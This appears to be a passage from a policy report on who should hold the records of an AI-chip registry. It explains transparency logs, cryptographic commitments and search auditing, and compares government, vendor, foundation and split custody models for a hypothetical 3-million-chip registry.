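AB is the hash of A's and B's hashes together, ABCD is the hash of AB and CD, and so on. Altering entry C therefore changes CD, ABCD and the root. The log regularly publishes a signed tree head, which contains the root, the number of entries, the time and the log's digital signature.

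An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. To prove that C is there, the log supplies three hashes: D, AB and EFGH. The person checking does the rest:

1. Hash entry C.
2. Combine the result with D to get CD.
3. Combine AB with CD to get ABCD.
4. Combine ABCD with EFGH to get the root, and compare it with the root in the signed tree head.

The checker never sees the other seven entries. Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so a proof for a registry of 3 million chips needs only 22 hashes, or 704 bytes at 32 bytes each.

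A consistency proof shows that the log has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose it had six entries yesterday and has eight today. Yesterday's root was the hash of ABCD and EF. The log supplies ABCD, EF and GH. The checker combines the first two to reproduce yesterday's root, then uses all three to reproduce today's. If both match, entries A to F have not changed. For a log of 3 million entries, the proof needs at most 23 hashes, according to the formula for the second version of the system in *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling).

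### Who watches the logs

Website owners look for false certificates, often through a monitoring service, while browser makers check that the logs work properly. According to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), Google's Chrome team runs software that tests whether logs are available, contain the certificates their operators promised to include, and have consistent trees. The team's engineers aim to respond to problems within 24 hours.

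A dishonest log could still keep two trees, showing Google one that omits a false certificate and people in Iran one that includes it. Each tree would pass every test on its own, but their roots would differ. If the two groups compared signed tree heads, the log's signatures on conflicting histories would prove that it had cheated or malfunctioned. Laurie and colleagues leave such comparisons outside their specification and warn that users therefore still have to trust each log.

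Browsers reduce this risk by requiring timestamps from more than one log, so several operators would have to cheat together. Chrome also checks some of the timestamps its users encounter. Outside organisations, called witnesses, can add another defence by signing a tree head only after checking that it is consistent with the last one they signed. A browser that required signatures from several witnesses would be much harder to fool with a private tree.

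So far, accidents have caused more trouble for the logs than dishonesty has. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In four cases, a log signed inconsistent tree heads. Operators' mistakes caused some of these, including one in which an operator gave a test log the key of a real one. Ayer attributes two other failures to cosmic rays, which can flip a single bit in memory. An alarm from a chip registry's log would therefore need investigation before anyone accused the operator of tampering.

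In March 2025 an overloaded database caused one of these failures at Nessie 2025, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert. Blevins (2025) reports in *DigiCert working to address log issues* that the log's storage could handle 10,000 operations a second but needed to handle at least 20,000. Some certificates were still missing from the tree several days after DigiCert had accepted them. Google had emailed DigiCert about missed deadlines on 17 March, but DigiCert's staff did not act on automatic warnings about Nessie until 31 March. The company blamed alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear responsibility, and recommended retiring the log.

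### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The original logs have become expensive to run. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) put the cost of its old logs at nearly $1 million a year and scheduled them to close on 28 February 2026. Their replacements store the tree as simple files that never change. They also add each certificate to the tree before returning a timestamp, so the timestamp is no longer just a promise to add the certificate later. One such log costs about $10,000 a year, according to Feisty Duck.

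Chrome began taking applications for the new logs in April 2025. *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025) required them to add entries within one minute. At first, every certificate also needed a timestamp from an old-style log, in case the new software failed. In November, Chrome proposed dropping this requirement no earlier than mid-March 2026 (DeBlasio, *Discussion*, 2025).

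DigiCert reports that Chrome's rules also required authorities to log all their website certificates by 15 June 2026. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a new kind of certificate that consists largely of a proof of its inclusion in a public tree, so an authority cannot issue one without logging it. Google plans to start introducing these certificates publicly in early 2027.

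### Hiding the entries of a chip registry

Certificates are public, but Lindmark Cloud would not want its list of chips published. A public log for a chip registry would therefore store a commitment to each entry instead of the entry itself. As *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains, a commitment must be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the content, and binding, meaning nobody can later open it to show different content.

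A plain hash of a serial number is binding, but it doesn't hide the number. Serial numbers like 0041192 have seven digits, so there are only 10 million possibilities, and an attacker could hash them all on a laptop in seconds to find the match. Adding the owner and site to the hash would hardly help, because 400 owners and 1,000 known sites would bring the total to only 4 trillion combinations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) says Bitcoin-mining chips can compute 200 trillion hashes a second. Even at a hundredth of that speed, trying every combination would take two seconds.

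Lindmark can prevent this by adding a secret 256-bit random number to each entry before hashing it. An attacker who guessed the serial number, owner and site would still have to guess the random number, which has far too many possible values to try. Each entry needs its own number. If Lindmark used the same number for all of them, revealing one entry and its number to someone would let them guess the rest.

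Suppose Lindmark records in March that chip 0041192 is in Luleå, and customs officers find it in Shenzhen in November. Lindmark claims that in May it reported selling the chip. BIS asks for the May entry, its random number and an inclusion proof. If Lindmark wrote the entry after the chip turned up, it can't produce a proof that matches a tree head from May.

The log would still show how many entries arrived and when. If Lindmark submitted 5,000 commitments in one afternoon, a rival could guess that it had just received 5,000 chips. The custodian could instead submit one batch of the same size every day for all owners together, adding dummy commitments when needed to fill it.

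A log that never deletes anything can also work with rules on deleting old data, because once Lindmark and the custodian destroy an entry and its random number, the commitment left in the log is useless to a thief. Losing the random number by accident would make the commitment just as useless to BIS, so Lindmark should keep a backup of the number, perhaps split between custodians like the Clipper keys.

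### Logging officials' searches

The same kind of log can record what officials do. Laurie and colleagues note that the mechanism works for any binary data, so an entry could be a commitment to one search, including the official's name, the case number, the reason and the exact question. Copying each search to an outside auditor already makes it harder for BIS to delete the evidence, and a public log also prevents the auditor from deleting it without being noticed.

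The registry would need a rule, similar to the one browsers apply to certificates, that it shows no results until the search is confirmed to be in the log. If several custodians held shares of the registry's key, each could require an inclusion proof before helping to decrypt anything. This would prevent even a BIS administrator with full control of the agency's own computers from searching in secret.

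The public would see how many searches BIS made, but not whom they concerned. When BIS later told Lindmark about a search, it could open the commitment to show that it hadn't made up the reason afterwards. Opening the commitment would not expose an official who gave a false reason at the start. The log would also miss any access that the software didn't count as a search, as happened with one of the FBI's filters.

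### Leaving the detailed records with the operator

Commitments also make it possible to leave the most sensitive records in the data centre. The operator keeps the readable data, and a regulator or another body stores only hashes, which it can use later to check whatever the operator shows it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed such a system for checking rules on large training runs:

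1. At random moments, software built into an AI chip copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the operator's storage.
2. The chip keeps a hash of the copy, or signs it and sends it to a server the inspectors trust.
3. The operator keeps a transcript of the training, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their hashes. For each hash, the operator must identify the matching transcript, at first by giving only hashes of it.
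5. The operator loads the transcript onto isolated computers that both sides trust. These rerun parts of the training and report whether the results match and whether the run obeyed the rules.

The inspectors never see the code or data. They also need few inspections to catch a large run, because it uses so many chips. Shavit calculated that inspecting about 770 chips a year, at an operator with 100,000 chips, would give a 90% chance of catching a run at least twice a limit of about 10²⁵ operations. But researchers had already found ways to fake the evidence in earlier versions of step 5, and Shavit left the design of a reliable test as an open problem.

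In 2026 Cankaya and colleagues proposed hashing at the data centre's network connections instead of on the chip. Their device would hash all traffic entering or leaving and send only the hashes to the inspectors. An optical splitter would give the operator a copy of that signal, so the operator could check that the device sent nothing else. The inspectors could later pick a hash and require the operator to reproduce the matching traffic in a secure facility. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them.

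Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, for 100,000 chips serving chatbots, the operator would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year and the inspectors up to 200. The operator's disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and more efficient storage could greatly reduce that cost. Nobody has yet tested the complete device. It would miss any connection that bypassed it, and an operator might hide information inside permitted traffic.

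Other designs commit to the training process itself. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes short fingerprints of the model and data at each step, so a checker can challenge any step later. In *OVIG* (2026), a company posts its commitments before anyone chooses which stretches of training to check, so it can't prepare honest records for those stretches alone. But *OVIG* does not protect the company's data during a dispute, when the company may have to show it to the checkers.

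Hackers who broke into the inspectors' store, or a foreign court that ordered the inspectors to hand over everything, would get hashes they could not read. The operator's store would become a more tempting target, though, because these designs require the operator to keep material it might otherwise delete. Under Shavit's plan, this includes intermediate versions of the model.

The operator must also keep the records available for inspectors, since nobody can rebuild a lost file from its hash. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as a financial auditor might. The penalty for missing records would need to be almost as severe as the penalty for refusing, or a company with something to hide could claim that a disk had failed.

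### False entries and missing chips

If Lindmark lodges a false entry, the log will preserve it unaltered. On the web, a site's owner can read the logs and recognise a certificate it didn't request. Outsiders can't do this for chips, because commitments hide the contents of the entries. If Lindmark registered 400 chips in Luleå that were really in Shenzhen, the tree would still pass every test, and a neighbour who knew the Luleå building was empty could not read the entry.

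It is also easier to leave a chip out of a registry than to leave a certificate out of the logs, because an unregistered chip works as well as any other. A website stops working in major browsers if its certificate is missing from the logs, so its owner has a strong reason to get it logged.

In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten address part of this problem for nuclear disarmament talks. They suggest that North Korea could commit to a full list of its nuclear sites at the start of negotiations and reveal them one at a time. Each of 151,200 points on the map has its own position in a hash tree, and that position holds a commitment either to a site or to nothing. If American intelligence suspected a site at one point, North Korea could open the commitment for that point and show whether it had declared a site there, without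 revealing any others.

A chip registry could similarly reserve a place for each of the 10 million possible serial numbers. A proof would need 24 hashes instead of 22, and outsiders could not tell the empty places from the full ones. Customs officers who seized a chip could ask the registry to open that chip's place. Nobody could add a backdated entry to an earlier tree.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) adds zero-knowledge proofs, which show that data meets a condition without revealing the data. Lindmark could use one to prove that the number of its registered chips in a country did not exceed a limit, but the proof would not cover chips it had not registered. Philippe and colleagues rely on physical inspections to test whether a declaration is correct and complete, and a chip registry would need inspections too. An empty place in the tree can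 prove that Lindmark failed to register a chip, but only after someone has found the chip.

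## One chip registry under four custody models

The invented registry of 3 million chips allows a direct comparison of the custody models, by putting the same data through the same events. At first, none of these four versions has extra safeguards such as search limits or outside audits:

- BIS stores every entry in readable form.
- Each chipmaker stores the entries for its own chips. If Nvidia made 90% of them, it has 2.7 million.
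- A foundation in Geneva, funded by a fixed fee per chip, stores every entry in readable form.
- Organisations in Canada, Sweden and Switzerland each store the encrypted entries. Every entry has its own key, and any two of the three organisations must cooperate to open it.

The table gives the likely result of each event and the case that suggests it.

| Event | BIS | Chipmakers | Geneva foundation | Split custody |
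|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals an administrator's password | Exposes all 3 million entries, as at OPM | Exposes 2.7 million entries if the thief gets into Nvidia, as with Microsoft's email | Exposes all 3 million entries, but fewer names if it uses codes like the CAT's | Exposes nothing readable, as with half a Clipper key |
| An employee looks up Lindmark Cloud | Exposes Lindmark's whole list, as with the leaked tax returns | Exposes Lindmark's Nvidia chips, as with the accounts at Twitter | Exposes the whole list, and the foundation may only be able to dismiss the employee, like the IAEA | Exposes nothing, unless an official sends a convincing false request, as with Clipper |
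| Sales staff want the data | BIS has none, but other agencies may ask, as with taxpayers' addresses | They may get it, as at Amazon | Little risk unless rival companies own the custodian, as with the CAT | One custodian's staff can read nothing, as with Clipper |
| An American court orders disclosure of Lindmark's entries | An American agency already has them, as with SWIFT's messages at the Treasury | Nvidia probably has to comply, even from a server abroad, like Microsoft | Depends on whether it has American offices or assets, as SWIFT did | Exposes nothing, because no custodian is American, unlike Clipper's |
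| An investigator must trace 2,000 missing chips within a day | About an hour, since BIS searches its own copy as the NSA did | Hours, with gaps for chips outside Fleet Intelligence | Hours, or up to ten business days if companies keep the names, as with the CAT | Hours on a weekday but over two days at a weekend, a delay like those the key escrow critics expected |

### Stolen passwords and disloyal staff

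BIS might notice a thief within days, as CISA did, or only after many months, as OPM did. Requiring a physical security key and capping daily searches would limit the damage, as long as no administrator could lift the cap alone.

Nvidia's version gives an attacker more ways to reach the data. According to its release notes, Nvidia has made all Fleet Intelligence data available through a public programming interface, which customers' software can use with an access key. Nvidia has added a firewall and basic limits on the rate of requests, but a thief with Lindmark's key could probably download Lindmark's records without breaking into Nvidia's systems. A stolen Nvidia administrator's password might expose every company's records, not just Lindmark's.

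Under split custody, a thief would need to compromise a second custodian or take over an investigator's account at BIS, so BIS would still need the cap.

BIS and the foundation could send their logs to an outside auditor to catch a dishonest employee. Nvidia could too, but its current terms don't require it. Under split custody, someone who wanted to buy Lindmark's list would have to bribe people at two organisations, and either could report the offer.

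### Sales staff and courts

Only the chipmakers have sales staff with an obvious use for the registry. They may also be able to get similar data by asking customers for it. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report by The Information that Nvidia makes specialist GPU clouds name their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates them chips. Nvidia declined to comment. If the report is right, barring sales staff from the registry would achieve less than it seems to, because a cloud company short of chips can hardly refuse Nvidia's request. The law would also have to limit what a chipmaker may ask its customers for.

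Some of these requests may help Nvidia comply with export controls. Faisal writes that Nvidia had already said it would not sell to customers that rent more than half their GPU capacity to Chinese firms. An independent auditor could confirm that share without giving Nvidia any names.

BIS has no commercial use for the data, but a trade negotiator might want to know how many chips another country has. A law could restrict the registry to export enforcement, but someone outside the Commerce Department would have to enforce it, since the Commerce Secretary might want the data for other purposes.

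Under government custody, BIS would protect Lindmark's data well against every government except its own. Lindmark is Swedish, so an American court is foreign to it, but the court order hardly matters because the American government already has Lindmark's entries. A Chinese court would probably get nothing from BIS, since governments are usually immune from such orders in each other's courts, but it could put pressure on Nvidia through its staff and business in China.

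The Geneva foundation could refuse an American order if it kept its offices, money and cloud suppliers out of the United States, but a Swiss court could still make it open everything. Under split custody, opening the entries would require orders in two countries. This would also help with secret orders, because a custodian forbidden to warn Lindmark still could not read the entries on its own.

### Tracing 2,000 chips in a day

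The fifth event shows the drawback of this protection. At 6 p.m. on a Friday in Washington, BIS learns that 2,000 chips have not reached a data centre in Malaysia. It has their serial numbers from the invoice and wants each chip's last known owner, site and location reply before anyone can move the chips again.

If BIS holds the registry, an analyst enters the serial numbers, a second official approves the search, and the results could be ready within an hour. The foundation could be almost as fast if it paid someone to work nights.

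Nvidia could also answer quickly, but it may not know who owns a chip after two resales. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. If the missing chips were typical of the 3 million in the registry, only about 67 would be enrolled in it. The planned requirement for GPU clouds outside the United States will raise that share, though Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has given no start date. Chips that disappear on the way to a data centre might never be enrolled. Nvidia's records can also contain errors. Nvidia once fixed a fault that showed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips, which could have sent an investigator to the wrong machine.

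Split custody is the slowest. It is midnight in Sweden and Switzerland, so only the Canadian custodian might still be open. If the others return at 9 a.m. on Monday, BIS will have waited 57 hours, even though decrypting 2,000 entries takes seconds. The custodians could avoid this delay by keeping duty officers on call who may immediately open the entries for up to 2,000 named serial numbers. BIS could not use this procedure to ask for everything Lindmark owns, and a judge would review each emergency request on the next working day.

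All four versions would have some gaps, because Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce require different checks for different regions and companies. Some of the 2,000 chips might have answered a ping that afternoon, while the only evidence for others might be a company's statement from the spring.

### Why the ten cases point in different directions

In all ten cases, the choice of who stored the records did not determine who could read them or whether they were accurate. Access limits worked better when an outsider could enforce them, as under the SWIFT agreement, than when the custodian enforced its own, as at Amazon and the phone carriers. The American reporting rules and the Chip Security Act are weaker evidence, because neither has operated as drafted.

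The cases differ partly because some records are much more sensitive than others. Anyone may read a website's certificate, so thousands of outsiders can help check the logs. Governments would not publish the designs of their nuclear plants, so the IAEA lets them keep the most sensitive designs on their own premises.

The number of searches also matters. SWIFT's overseers reviewed about 27 searches a day, few enough for someone to consider each one. Clipper's successors would have had to answer requests from thousands of police agencies, each within two hours. Microsoft's mail servers open messages constantly, so requiring several organisations to approve every access would make email unusable.

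Custodians' incentives explain much of the rest. Phone carriers had little reason to falsify their call records, but the exchanges had little incentive to control the costs of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT).

### A custodian for each kind of record

Compute monitoring data varies in the same ways, so different custodians suit different records.

| Record | Custodian | What the government receives |
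|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Three organisations in different countries, any two of which can open an entry | Entries for named serial numbers at any hour; a company's full list only if a judge approves |
| Location checks | An independent operator that deletes detailed results after 30 days | Failed checks, and a monthly pass or fail for each chip |
| Customer identity records | The cloud provider | Files on particular customers, through legal process |
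| Notices of large training runs or clusters | A government agency, on an isolated system | The full notice |
| Telemetry | The data-centre operator, with hashes at an independent body | Answers to specific questions during an inspection |

The registry is the best candidate for split custody. No company needs a complete record of resales for its own business, and most government searches would concern a few named chips. Splitting the key would also cut the risk of theft to about a seventh of the risk with one custodian, by the earlier estimate. A public log of commitments would show if anyone had rewritten entries.

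Location checks are harder to split, because whoever runs a landmark server sees each reply as it arrives. The operator should therefore not be a chip vendor, and should know each chip only by a code number.

Cloud providers already need to know who their customers are, so leaving identity records with them creates few new copies. Telemetry should stay with the operator because it is the most detailed of the five records and a regulator would rarely need it. Customers could still choose to send Nvidia data about faults, preferably without serial numbers or network addresses.

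Notices of large training runs should go to the government even though they are very sensitive. Officials have to read each notice when it arrives, so splitting its key would protect little. Fifteen companies reporting every quarter would also send only 60 notices a year, few enough for an agency to keep on a computer with no internet connection. The details of how a company guards its model weights should stay on its premises, where inspectors can read them.

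### The case for one government database

A supporter of central government custody could object that this arrangement helps smugglers. An investigator might need to know who owned a chip, when it last answered a ping and who was renting it. A single database could combine these records in seconds, but under this arrangement the investigator would have to ask several custodians, any of whom could be slow. BIS officials also answer to Congress and the courts and can go to prison for some leaks, while a foundation in Geneva is much less accountable to voters.

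The worry about speed is reasonable, and BIS could test it with four unannounced drills a year. In each drill, it would send the custodians 2,000 serial numbers and time their answer. If they took more than four hours in two of the four drills, BIS should get its own copy of the chips' serial numbers, owners and sites, but not their location history.

The registry's completeness depends more on who must report and whether inspectors check the reports than on where the entries are stored. Central custody at BIS could even make a worldwide registry less complete, because the other 59 countries with chip owners would have little reason to make their companies report to an American agency. The agency's accountability to Congress would not reassure them much.

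The objection is stronger for a registry that covers only American exports. BIS already has the licence files, and the three custodians do not exist. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act this month, BIS will probably be the only body ready to keep the registry when the rules take effect. BIS could start with the search controls already described, and the law could set a date for moving to split custody.

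### The case for leaving the records with vendors

Supporters of vendor custody could object that any new custodian is another target for hackers, and that a small foundation would struggle to hire security engineers as good as Nvidia's. Nvidia can already authenticate its own chips, and its abilities may go further than the industry has admitted. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

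The argument about new targets is right for identity records and telemetry, so companies should keep them. It is weaker for the registry, because probably nobody has a complete record of resales yet. Whoever compiles one will create a target, and if Nvidia held it, the telemetry Nvidia also holds would make the record more revealing.

Foster's account also suggests a problem with relying on a vendor's expertise. If it is accurate, a regulator who trusted the industry's public statements would have underestimated what Nvidia could do.

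Regulators can use Nvidia's expertise without giving it the records. Nvidia could confirm that a chip's signature was genuine, while an independent operator timed the chip's reply and stored the result. This might also help Nvidia sell chips abroad. In November it announced a national security team, under a vice president for global intelligence, that will work with the intelligence community, so some foreign buyers may not want it to keep a list of where their chips are.
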